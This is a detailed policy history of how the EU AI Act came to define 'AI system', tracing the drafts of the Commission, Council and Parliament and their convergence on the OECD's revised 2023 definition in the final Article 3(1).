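# The European Parliament's March 2023 agreement to use the OECD definition of "AI system" in the AI Act

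## The Commission's list of AI techniques and the Council's narrower text, 2021–2022

On 3 March 2023 the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, agreed how the law should define an "AI system". They chose wording close to a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission had instead tied the definition to an annexed list of programming techniques.

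The AI Act bans some uses of AI systems, places heavy duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk, and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots. None of these rules apply to software outside the Act's definition of an AI system, whatever harm it might do. ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the news site Euractiv, which called the definition "a critical part of the discussions" for this reason.

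The 2021 proposal listed credit scoring as a high-risk use. If a bank scored loan applicants with a statistical formula of a kind lenders have used for decades, whether it had to meet the requirements on data, documentation and human oversight would depend largely on whether the formula counted as an AI system.

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the draft and must both agree to the result. The briefing *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the two bodies as being on an equal footing and names Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania as co-rapporteurs, the members who led Parliament's work.

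Parliament, the Council and the Commission each settle a position before they meet in "trilogues" to agree one final text. In the Council, national officials negotiate drafts, chaired by the country that holds the six-month rotating presidency, and ministers then adopt a position called the "general approach". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) dates the AI Act proposal to 21 April 2021, the general approach to 6 December 2022, and both Parliament's vote and the first trilogue to 14 June 2023.

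The articles of an EU law are legally binding, while its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, guide interpretation but create no rules of their own. A law can also empower the Commission to adopt delegated or implementing acts. A delegated act can change parts of the law without a new full legislative procedure, but Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this only for "non-essential elements". An implementing act sets out details so that the law applies uniformly, and member states oversee the Commission's use of this power through a committee.

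### The OECD definition and the Commission's two-part test

In May 2019, the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, a non-binding set of principles for trustworthy AI that governments endorse. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" whose predictions, recommendations or decisions serve "human-defined objectives" and influence "real or virtual environments". Such systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The definition does not depend on how a system works internally.

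The Commission borrowed about half of this. Under Article 3(1) of its proposal, an AI system was software that met two conditions:

1. Its makers had developed it with at least one of the techniques in Annex I.
2. It could, for objectives that humans had defined, "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence the environments it interacts with.

The output condition is close to the OECD's wording, with "content" added. "Software" replaced "machine-based system", and autonomy moved out of the definition into a recital. The technique condition was the Commission's own. Its annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three categories:

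- **Machine learning**, in which a program derives its behaviour from data. The annex named supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and deep learning among the methods.
- **Logic- and knowledge-based approaches**, in which a program reasons from recorded facts and rules. The examples were expert systems, knowledge bases, symbolic reasoning, inference and deductive engines, knowledge representation and inductive logic programming.
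- **Statistical approaches**, together with Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in) and search and optimisation methods, which look through many possible solutions for a good one.

The 2021 technique list is unrelated to Annex I of the final Act, which lists product-safety laws. Article 4 of the proposal let the Commission amend the list by delegated act as the market and technology changed, provided that new entries were similar to those already listed.

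The bank's formula meets both conditions because it uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction for an objective that the lender chose. A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages also produces an output for a human objective, so it falls outside the definition only if it uses none of the listed techniques. Nearly all useful software would meet the output condition on a generous reading, so the list was the main test of whether software counted as an AI system.

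The Commission gave its reasons in recital 6, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prints beside Parliament's later amendment. The definition was meant to provide legal certainty while leaving room for future technology. It would describe AI by its functions and add a list of techniques that the Commission would keep up to date. Part of the argument was that AI was changing quickly, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) opens by calling it a "fast evolving family of technologies". In slides presenting the proposal, Salvatore Scalzo said the aim was to cover all AI, including traditional symbolic programs, machine learning and hybrids of the two, in wording neutral enough to include techniques not yet invented.

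The Commission's definition depended on named techniques, so "neutral" is an odd word for it, but the list was so broad that the choice of technique would rarely matter. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), published five days before the official proposal, concluded that the Commission meant "to cast a wide net" and predicted that the definition would face close scrutiny and perhaps amendment.

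A reasonable argument for the broad definition was that it set only the outer boundary of the law. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described a "hybrid approach" that combined a broad definition of AI with defined categories and use cases. Scalzo likewise presented the law as regulating concrete high-risk uses, not the technology as such. On this view, counting a spreadsheet model as an AI system does little harm, because few or no duties apply if nobody uses it for anything sensitive.

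### What the member states objected to

Many governments objected to the Commission's list of techniques. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of 18 November 2021, puts comments from 17 member states beside the Commission's text. Austria thought the list would turn "almost any modern software code" into an AI application. Estonia thought it would cover every product built on data analytics and "much that is considered just IT". Denmark complained that it included common statistical systems that had existed for decades. Slovakia asked for a real example of an AI system built solely with techniques from the statistical category, and doubted that there was one.

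Portugal argued most carefully that the list was too broad. The proposal defined AI by reference to an annex titled "Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches". That title could be read as limiting "logic-based approaches" to those that belong to AI, but the proposal gave no other way to tell which those were. The definition was therefore circular, and the list meant to narrow it covered practically every computational technique.

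Belgium said that police forces already used "intelligent" search engines and risk-assessment techniques that few people would call AI, and that in medicine even randomised controlled trials fell under "statistical approaches". The trial example is a weak one, because a trial is a study design, not software, but the worry seems fair for a program that analyses a trial's results.

In response to the outer-boundary argument, the Netherlands pointed out that the high-risk areas were also broad. Combined with a broad definition and a long list of techniques, they could cover algorithms that posed minimal risk to fundamental rights. Sweden had the same concern about law enforcement, where simple information systems running fixed, human-written algorithms might be classed as high-risk AI systems. These two comments matter more than the general complaints about breadth because they identify where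 an overly broad definition would impose burdens in practice.

The governments agreed on the problem but proposed different fixes. Denmark wanted the article itself to mention autonomy and noted that the OECD's definition did. The definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that had advised the Commission, also mentioned it. Denmark also asked for a recital excluding programs that only carry out codified rules. Portugal and Czechia preferred to adopt the expert group's definition outright. Estonia wanted to limit the law to the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning. Poland wanted to remove statistical techniques, and France suggested removing the logic- and knowledge-based category, at least for products that sectoral law already covered.

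Spain instead wanted a broader definition. It proposed a fourth category, for techniques by which systems interact, such as game theory and negotiation. It also wanted to replace "software" with "machine-based system", so that the law would cover future hardware such as neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain.

The other objection was constitutional. Austria argued that if the definition fixes the law's scope, it is an essential element, and Article 290 TFEU does not allow the Commission to change it by delegated act. Poland agreed. Denmark and Estonia wanted the Council's lawyers to examine the point, and Spain raised it as a question. Czechia proposed deleting Article 4 of the draft AI Act, and recalled that the Council had already refused a similar arrangement in the EU's regulation on crypto-assets. Sweden would have kept the power but required at least three years between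 changes and a formal request from a qualified majority of member states.

This objection was hard to answer. So much software could meet the output condition that the list largely determined who had duties under the law, which makes it difficult to call the list non-essential. The requirement that new entries resemble existing ones offered little protection, because the existing entries already covered so much.

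### From the French draft to the general approach

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that submitted the final draft to ministers, describes the Council's work on the proposal under four presidencies. Portugal opened the discussions in spring 2021. Slovenia drafted a partial compromise that included the definition, and France presented the first complete compromise on 17 June 2022.

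According to Agence Europe (2022), a Brussels news service, several member states found the French version's definition "too broad and ambiguous" and thought that it still failed to separate AI systems from some conventional software. Czechia, which took over the presidency in July 2022, responded with a second compromise text that month. It kept the basic concepts of the OECD definition but covered only systems developed through machine learning or knowledge-based approaches, and it removed the Commission's power to update the definition by delegated act. Three more drafts followed between September and November. The member states' ambassadors accepted the final one unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December.

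The table sets the Council's Article 3(1) beside the two earlier definitions.

| Element | OECD 2019 definition | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing defined | machine-based system | software | system |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | in recital 6 only | "designed to operate with elements of autonomy" |
| Objectives | human-defined | human-defined | "a given set of objectives" |
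| Technique | none | any on the 2021 technique list | "machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches" |
| Route from input to output | none given | none given | the system "infers how to achieve" the objectives from data and inputs |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same as the Commission's, with content tied to generative AI |

The stated purpose was to provide "sufficiently clear criteria for distinguishing AI from more classical software systems". Several changes reflected requests from 2021. The article included autonomy, as Denmark and Spain had wanted. Recital 6 excluded systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which is close to what Denmark had asked for. The language about inputs and inference resembles an OECD description, longer than the one in the Recommendation,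 that Portugal had quoted in its comments.

The Council of the EU deleted the annex and moved two of its three categories of techniques into the article itself. It dropped the statistical category from the binding text, but the new recital 6a listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search and optimisation methods as examples of machine learning. A year earlier Czechia had argued that regression models did not pose the risks of AI and should be excluded, yet its own presidency steered through a text that named one of them as a machine-learning technique. If the bank's decades-old formula is a logistic regression, the bank would have struggled to argue that the law no longer covered it. It could still have pointed to the new requirements of autonomy and inference, but the recital classed its method as machine learning.

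The Council's text also left the boundary unclear for logic-based systems. Recital 6 excluded programs that execute rules written by people. Recital 6b counted expert systems as AI, although it explained that human experts usually write the knowledge base from which an inference engine draws new information. A tax-advice system that chains together a legal expert's rules and a benefits calculator that applies a ministry's rules both use rules written by people. The distinction must therefore depend on whether the program reasons or only executes rules, and the Council offered no test for that.

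The Council went further in limiting the Commission's powers. Its new Article 4 let the Commission specify the technical elements of the two approaches through implementing acts, with a committee of member-state representatives voting on each draft. The Commission could refine what counted as machine learning, but it could not add a third approach. This addressed most of the Article 290 complaint but made the definition less flexible, since covering a future kind of AI that fitted neither approach would have required amending the law. The final Act dropped the techniques from the definition, though recital 12 mentions them.

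BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, praised the Council's narrower definition a week before ministers met, though the same statement said its members were "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction. Parliament had not yet agreed on a definition. Benifei and Tudorache had published a draft report in April 2022, and the committee vote on it was due in the first quarter of 2023.

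## How Parliament's negotiators settled on OECD wording, November 2022 to June 2023

The idea of using the OECD's wording was about a year old when Parliament's political groups agreed to it. In March 2022 Eva Maydell, who was drafting the industry committee's opinion on the law, called for an internationally recognised definition in a text published for that committee (European Parliament, 2022). She belonged to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. On 31 March Nicola Beer, a German liberal, tabled an amendment in the same committee, recorded by the monitoring site Parltrack, that used the OECD's phrases "machine-based system" and "real or virtual environments". The amendment kept the 2021 list of techniques but said that AI systems "can be developed with" them, so the list would have given examples without limiting the definition.

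Benifei and Tudorache changed much less in their own draft report of April 2022. They kept the technique list as a condition and deleted "human-defined" before "objectives". The law firm Burges Salmon's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act one year on and further proposed amendments* noted that they gave no reason for the deletion. It suggested a possible one, that another AI system might set a system's objectives, and asked whether such a system should then escape the law.

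### The technique list leaves the draft

The co-rapporteurs dropped Annex I's list of techniques in autumn 2022. Euractiv had seen their new compromise text, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* reprints its report. According to the report, the co-rapporteurs took the definition out of Annex I because they thought it too important to be changed later through secondary legislation, which includes delegated acts. (The annex had held only the techniques; the definition itself was always in Article 3.) Austria had made much the same point in the Council a year earlier.

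The change probably came in late autumn. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a leaked batch of the co-rapporteurs' compromise amendments dated 21 October, still lists Article 4 among the Commission's delegated powers. The co-rapporteurs either decided on the change after that date or had not yet updated the cross-reference.

In place of the list, the new text set three conditions, and a system had to meet all of them:

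1. It receives data from machines or people.
2. It infers how to achieve a given set of goals, using learning, reasoning or modelling.
3. It generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the real or virtual environment it interacts with.

Of the three, only inference could have separated AI from other software, as the technique list had done before. A payroll program doesn't infer anything, unless someone stretches "reasoning" to cover arithmetic. A bank's credit formula, fitted to the records of past borrowers, could reasonably be called "modelling".

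The co-rapporteurs had probably borrowed this condition from the Council. The French news site ActuIA quotes an earlier presidency text in which AI systems "infer the means to achieve a given set of human-defined goals" by the same three methods (learning, reasoning or modelling). Euractiv reported that talks on the new wording were still at a very early stage.

### The argument over breadth

Negotiations sped up in February 2023. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported three technical meetings of several hours each in a single week. The co-rapporteurs then invited the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other political groups, to a five-hour session in Strasbourg on 15 February. Beforehand, they circulated new compromise texts on the definition, the law's scope, the high-risk categories and the banned practices, according to *Co-rapporteurs work toward European Parliament's AI Act position*,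 in which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarized Euractiv's reporting. The meeting covered only half its agenda, according to *Highlights from the Past Weeks* (2023) by eco, the German internet industry association.

The groups disagreed about how much software the law should cover. The EPP wanted to limit the definition to systems based on machine learning, while centre-left members wanted a broader one aimed at automated decision-making in general, according to AI-24's blog post *EU Adopts OECD Definition for AI in AI Act* (2023). The post closely follows Euractiv's article and names no individual members. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* describes the same split but also relies on Euractiv. This account is only approximate, and Maydell's call for an international definition suggests that not everyone in the EPP insisted on limiting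 the definition to machine learning.

Outside Parliament, the case for a narrow definition came mostly from industry. In January, Grady (2023) argued in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* that the broad definition penalised technologies that posed no novel risks, and that the law should cover only the approaches that create significant challenges. On 23 February, fourteen trade associations, including those representing Europe's carmakers, insurers and medical-device makers, asked for a definition that "is in line with OECD work, and does not include non-AI tools". They did not specify those tools in their letter, Insurance Europe's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). Which tools counted as non-AI mattered a good deal to insurers, who have long priced policies with statistical formulas.

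The day before that letter, Renda and Engler (2023) made the fullest case for a broad definition in *What's in a name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS. They argued that simple programs can do the same harm as complex ones. Even the most rudimentary automated process can hurt someone if there is an error in their data, and researchers had documented racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. If nobody explains a decision, a linear regression is as opaque to the person affected as a neural network.

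Their other main argument was that developers could avoid a law covering only machine learning by training a model and then translating it into step-by-step code. For example, a bank might train a decision tree on past loans and have a programmer copy its branches into ordinary if-then rules. This would work well against a definition based only on the finished product, but less well against one based on how the software was developed, like the Commission's, because machine learning would still have produced the rules. The argument still holds up in one respect, because a regulator who saw only the finished code might not be able to tell that machine learning had been used.

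Renda and Engler also thought a broad definition would provide more certainty, since many products mix machine learning with expert systems and a narrow definition would split them into regulated and unregulated parts. They thought a broad definition would cope better with techniques not yet invented and would match the international definitions. They considered that match essential if other countries were to follow the EU's rules, though both had doubts that other countries would.

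Renda and Engler replied to the charge of over-regulation that two filters limited which AI systems would face duties: the list of techniques in Annex I and the high-risk classification, which the Commission expected to cover fewer than 10% of AI systems. But the co-rapporteurs' draft had already dropped the Annex I list. That left only the high-risk categories, and the Netherlands had complained in 2021 that those were also broad. In case the categories proved too broad, Renda and Engler proposed that a new AI Office work with sectoral regulators to specify which techniques counted as high-risk in which settings.

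The disagreement between Grady and the CEPS paper is really about the purpose of the law. A law meant to deal with what is new about AI should not cover old statistical methods, but the age of a method hardly matters if the purpose is to protect people from bad automated decisions.

Both camps could accept the OECD's wording. The trade associations specifically requested it and expected it to exclude ordinary software, while Renda and Engler recommended it because it excluded no technique. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* also reports that several political groups and a number of sectoral organisations had requested alignment with the OECD. In February, however, Renda and Engler wrote that Parliament was leaning towards the definition used by the US standards agency NIST, which they also considered broad. *EU AI Act moves towards the final stages*, a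 note on the June vote by the law firm Freshfields, still described Parliament's text as drawing on the work of both the OECD and NIST.

### The wording of 3 March

The political groups' representatives agreed on the definition on 3 March 2023, and Euractiv, which had seen the text, reported it on 7 March. The text defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy". For "explicit or implicit objectives", it had to be able to produce output "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influenced "physical or virtual environments". Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* (2023) quotes the same wording from a compromise draft dated 3 March.

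| Element | OECD 2019 definition | Parliament, 3 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thing defined | "machine-based system" | the same |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy", in a separate sentence | the same words, inside the definition |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Verb | "make" | "generate output such as" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same three |
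| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Inference from input | none | none |
| Technique | none | none |

The change to the objectives is the most substantive. A company might train a hiring program on its past decisions without telling it to prefer graduates of certain universities. If the past decisions favoured those graduates, the program may favour them too, and under "human-defined" the company could have argued that nobody had defined that objective. The phrase "implicit objectives" rules out that argument. It also completes the change the co-rapporteurs had begun a year earlier, when they deleted "human-defined" without explanation. The OECD adopted the same phrase when it revised its definition that November.

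The phrase "generate output such as" is closer to the Commission's text than to the OECD's, and it turns the OECD's closed list of three outputs into a list of examples. Replacing "real" with "physical" changes little, except that it avoids implying that virtual environments are not real.

The groups also left out a requirement, found in both the co-rapporteurs' autumn draft and the Council's general approach, that a system infer how to reach its goals. The OECD's 2019 definition had no such requirement, and by following it Parliament lost the only condition in its own draft that could have separated AI from other software in the binding text.

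It is hard to say whether the deal narrowed the Commission's definition. eco told its members that the deal narrowed it, as the Council's text had. Parliament had added autonomy, but the phrase "varying levels" sets no minimum. It had also removed the condition on techniques, which could only let more software in. Without the recitals, the new article was at least as broad as the one that 17 governments had criticised in 2021. Most of the narrowing that the groups agreed on is in the recitals.

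### What each side got in the recitals

The adopted recitals, which Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* prints in full, contain a good part of the compromise. Reports of the talks do not record which group asked for which sentence, but it is fairly easy to see who each one suited.

For those who wanted a narrow law, the negotiators used recital 6 to base the definition on key characteristics of AI, "such as its learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities", and so distinguish it from "simpler software systems or programming approaches". The same three capabilities had appeared in the autumn draft's inference condition. The negotiators moved them from the article to the preamble, so they would guide courts but not bind them.

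The same recital sets a minimum for autonomy, "at least some degree of independence of actions from human controls". It sets a much lower bar for influencing an environment, which a system can do "even by merely introducing new information to it". Any program that shows a number on a screen meets that condition. A payroll program that runs overnight can therefore meet much of the definition, because it operates without human intervention and influences its environment. One could argue that a wage calculation is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, but the definition introduces those outputs with "such as", which weakens the argument. The line about simpler software is the main reason the program is excluded.

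Recital 6a begins on the same side, close to Grady's view of what the law was for. It says that the law is aimed at "new potential risks" from delegating control to AI systems, in particular those that can evolve after deployment. But it then says that the law also needs to close the gaps that "comparably simpler techniques", among them decision trees, Bayesian estimation and knowledge-based approaches, can create, particularly in combination with machine learning. That is nearer to the position of the centre-left and of Renda and Engler, and it fits poorly with recital 6. Neither recital offers a test for deciding which software is simple enough to leave out and which is simple but still needs regulating.

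The bank's formula would probably still have counted as an AI system. Recital 6a describes machine learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, and fitting a logistic regression to old loan records does that. Credit scoring remained on Parliament's list of sensitive uses. Parliament removed an exemption for small providers that had built a system for their own use and added one for systems that detect financial fraud.

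Under Recital 6b, a larger system that contains AI counts as a single AI system if it "would not function without the AI component in question". Suppose a recruitment platform ranks applicants with a trained model. If the platform cannot show an employer any applicants without the ranking, its forms, messaging and calendar all become part of the AI system. If the employer can switch the ranking off and keep using the platform, the rule does not apply. The rule partly addresses Renda and Engler's worry about products split into regulated and unregulated parts, but it also gives developers a reason to make the AI component removable.

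By copying the OECD's three outputs, the negotiators dropped "content", which the Commission had also listed. They restored it through a sentence in recital 6 that calls content "a form of prediction". AI-24 explains this as a way to keep generative models such as ChatGPT from being left out of the definition. The description is reasonable for language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, but the drafting is roundabout. Although "such as" in the definition already left room for content, the recital elsewhere glosses outputs as "meaning predictions, recommendations or decisions", which reads like a closed list and makes the extra sentence necessary.

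Recital 6 also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends for it. A film service may intend its recommender to help people find films they will enjoy, while the software's objective is to maximise hours watched.

### From the deal to the plenary vote

The wording might still have changed. Biometric Update reported that Euractiv's unnamed sources expected "machine-based" to be dropped, and Inside Privacy relayed trade-press reports that Parliament would narrow the definition by removing the term and stressing autonomy. Removing a condition does not narrow a definition, so that account was at least partly muddled. "Machine-based" stayed. According to Recital 6, the term "refers to the fact that AI systems run on machines", so it excludes very little beyond procedures people carry out by hand.

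The negotiators had meanwhile turned to the high-risk rules. On 9 March, Wallace (2023) reported in *AI Act's definition of 'high risk' is final obstacle to a deal* that one of the two lead negotiators hoped to finish within "a couple of weeks". On 22 March, Agence Europe's *MEPs hold more meetings to reach common position on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023) listed the definition of AI among the points the groups had settled.

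The negotiators did not reach a full political deal until 27 April. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the deal added a condition to the high-risk classification, so that a system used in one of the listed areas would count as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A broad definition of AI would burden developers less if fewer of the systems it covered faced heavy duties. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that all groups had to support the compromise and could not table alternative amendments. The EPP kept some freedom to challenge the ban on biometric identification in recorded footage, but not the definition.

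Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, presents the bans and the rules for general-purpose AI as the main news. Further down, Civic Space Watch's copy says that members want a uniform definition "designed to be technology-neutral". Grady had used the same term in January to argue for a narrower law.

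The committee version, quoted in Data Protection Report's *The AI Act* (2023), differs from the March draft only in grammar. It changes "output" to "outputs" and turns "influencing" into a clause beginning with "that". The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

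Three amendments adopted that day replaced the Commission's scheme. Amendment 165 put the new definition into Article 3(1), Amendment 708 deleted the 2021 list of techniques, and Amendment 212 deleted Article 4, which would have let the Commission update that list. The Council's general approach still named techniques in Article 3(1) and required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives.

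## The OECD's revised definition and the final Article 3(1), 2023–2024

The OECD was already revising its definition when Parliament's political groups agreed to use it on 3 March 2023. Its experts discussed the revision in sessions from 9 November 2022 to 6 October 2023. The OECD's digital-policy committee agreed on new wording on 16 October, and the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it on 8 November. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported the adoption and predicted that the EU would use the new text in its own law.

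EU negotiators had been waiting for the OECD's revised definition since the summer. Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023 and asked the other governments whether to move towards Parliament's definition, keep the Council's, or wait for the OECD, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a digital-rights group's newsletter, reported that the presidency found Parliament's definition too broad. Other governments agreed and wanted to keep the Council's general approach, but support was growing for waiting until the OECD had finished. Industry was still pressing for a narrower text. The German AI Association wanted the law to cover only AI systems and not "any advanced software", according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #33*.

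Ceraulo and Reis expected tricky negotiations over the definition. If there were any, officials seem to have handled them. The definition was not among the three political topics that the Council of the EU listed for the trilogue of early October, or the twelve it listed in its note of 24 November for the last trilogue, in December. By then the negotiators had a text that neither Parliament nor the Council had written, which probably made it easier for both to accept.

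### What the OECD changed and why

Under the OECD's 2023 definition, an AI system is machine-based and has "explicit or implicit objectives". It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and these "can influence physical or virtual environments". The examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The definition adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The OECD explained the changes in a post soon after adoption and published an explanatory memorandum on 5 March 2024 (OECD, 2024).

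The 2019 text had required "human-defined" objectives. The OECD dropped the requirement because a system's objectives can also be implicit. Its first example is driving software that follows traffic rules without any stated objective of protecting lives. Its second is a language model such as ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from people's feedback on its answers. OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that summarises the memorandum, describes four overlapping cases:

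- A developer encodes the objective directly, for example as a function to maximise.
- The objective is implicit in rules, such as "If the traffic light is red, stop."
- The objective is implicit in training data, and the engineers may not know what it is.
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance, as when a recommender gradually learns what a user likes.

According to the same post, people can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development. The OECD therefore did not imply that machines choose their own goals when it deleted "human-defined".

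The largest addition was inference, which in ordinary technical use is the step at which a finished system turns an input into an output. The OECD's example is a program that recognises objects in photographs by passing the pixels through a neural network. The network is a long formula of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations, and its output is a label. Inference described this way excludes very little, because a payroll program also computes an output from an input, and whether it does so through a "model" depends on how loosely one uses the word.

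The memorandum also uses "inference" for the building of a system, when a model is derived from inputs or data. This second meaning covers a trained network and apparently excludes a payroll program. The distinction is much weaker than it looks, though, because the OECD counts the knowledge, rules and code that people put into a system as "input", and it accepts models that people develop by hand.

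The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a subset of the outputs already listed. Parliament's negotiators had reasoned the same way in March. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical", mostly for clarity. It explains that virtual environments are real too, because they accept real actions from a system and send real signals back.

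Adaptiveness refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD considers this highly significant for regulation because the results of a safety check at launch may no longer hold once the system has learned from new data. A regulator would therefore need assurance about every future version, for any data the system might receive. Automated testing during updates can only partly reduce the problem.

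### Who copied whom

Parliament's March 2023 text already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" eight months before the OECD adopted both phrases, and the match is too close to be a coincidence.

Parliament's negotiators may have known what the OECD was drafting. *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, a news item on the site Multiplatform.AI, reports that they worded their definition to anticipate the revision. It cites no source, but the timing is consistent with the claim, since the expert sessions had begun the previous November.

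It is also possible that the OECD took the phrases from Parliament. One reason the OECD gives for "physical" is that it "aligns with other international processes", and the AI Act was the most prominent of these. The co-rapporteurs had also deleted "human-defined" in April 2022, seven months before the first expert session, so Parliament did not get that idea, at least, from the OECD's revision.

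Both accounts could be partly right. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD, and the European Commission takes part in its work, so the OECD and the EU could easily have seen each other's drafts. An OECD draft dated before 3 March 2023 would settle where the phrases began, but neither the OECD's post nor the news item cites one.

There is better evidence that the EU's timetable helped to hurry the OECD. The OECD had to review its 2019 Recommendation within five years, but its member countries agreed to update the definition urgently, before the review was finished. They wanted it to be technically accurate and to take account of generative AI. The OECD says they also wanted to align it with rules then being made in the EU and Japan, which would reinforce the OECD's "foundational position" in AI governance. The OECD's text then shaped the EU's law. According to the Multiplatform.AI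 item, EU policymakers had the new wording from mid-October, about three weeks before its formal adoption.

### The wording of Article 3(1)

The Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023 contains a table that sets the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position beside a draft agreement. The presidency marked the definition green, which meant that negotiators had provisionally agreed on it. The table names the institution whose text the draft follows for many provisions, but not for the definition, perhaps because the definition's main source was outside the EU.

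The draft became law almost unchanged. The version in the Official Journal of 12 July 2024, which Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) reproduces, differs from it only in grammar. Each phrase has a fairly clear history:

1. **"machine-based system"** is the OECD's 2019 term, which Parliament had adopted.
2. **"designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"** also comes from the OECD's 2019 text through Parliament.
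3. **"may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment"** appears in none of the three institutions' positions. The negotiators adapted it from the second sentence of the OECD 2023 definition.
4. **"for explicit or implicit objectives"** is in both Parliament's position and the OECD 2023 definition.
5. **"infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs"** is the OECD's 2023 wording. The Council had also required inference, but there the system inferred how to achieve its objectives.
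6. **"such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions"** follows the OECD's order. The Commission and the Council had put content first, and the draft agreement moves it to second place.
7. **"that can influence physical or virtual environments"** combines Parliament's environments with the OECD's "can". Under the earlier EU texts the outputs influenced an environment. Now they only need to be capable of it.

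The Council made the main concession, since the agreed article names no technique. In return, it got inference included in the binding text, where Parliament had not wanted it. The presidency told the member states' ambassadors that it considered the provisions marked green to fall within the general approach, as amended by mandates they had given it since July, though this was a generous reading in the case of the definition.

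The table shows how the main elements changed from one text to the next.

| Text | Thing defined | Autonomy | Objectives | Technique required | Inference | "Content" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | machine-based system | separate sentence | human-defined | none | no | no |
| Commission, April 2021 | software | recital only | human-defined | any on the 2021 technique list | no | yes |
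| Council, December 2022 | system | "elements of autonomy" | "a given set of objectives" | one of two approaches | how to achieve objectives | yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | machine-based system | "varying levels of autonomy" | explicit or implicit | none | no | recital only |
| OECD, November 2023 | machine-based system | separate sentence | explicit or implicit | none | how to generate outputs | yes |
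| Final Act, 2024 | machine-based system | "varying levels of autonomy" | explicit or implicit | none | how to generate outputs | yes |

The final article and the OECD's 2023 definition have identical wording from the phrase about objectives onwards. They differ in how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD mentions only in a separate sentence about AI systems in general.

The OECD had stopped saying that systems "operate with varying levels" of autonomy because readers might think that one system's level changes over time. The EU kept the phrase and applied it to a single system, which makes that misreading easier. Recital 12 of the Act partly corrects this by explaining that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The recital also makes autonomy look like a requirement for every AI system, whereas the OECD only observes that systems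 vary. The difference matters little in practice, because most software does something without a person directing each step.

The word "may" before "exhibit adaptiveness" matters more because it makes adaptiveness optional, so a developer cannot take a system out of the Act by preventing it from learning in use. Without "may", a model that its developer freezes before release would have fallen outside the law, as would a bank's credit formula that nobody refits after launch.

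### Recital 12

After the last trilogue, held from 6 to 8 December 2023, the Council of the EU announced that the definition followed the OECD's approach in order to give "sufficiently clear criteria for distinguishing AI from simpler software systems". The Council had given almost the same reason a year earlier for its own, quite different definition.

The OECD says in its post on the memorandum that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. It calls the definition inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex, and advises that anyone applying it in a specific context may need further criteria to narrow it. The EU's negotiators put their further criteria in the preamble, reworking the recitals in January 2024. These criteria appear in recital 6 of the text in the Council of the EU's note of 26 January and, with small changes of language,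 in recital 12 of the final Act.

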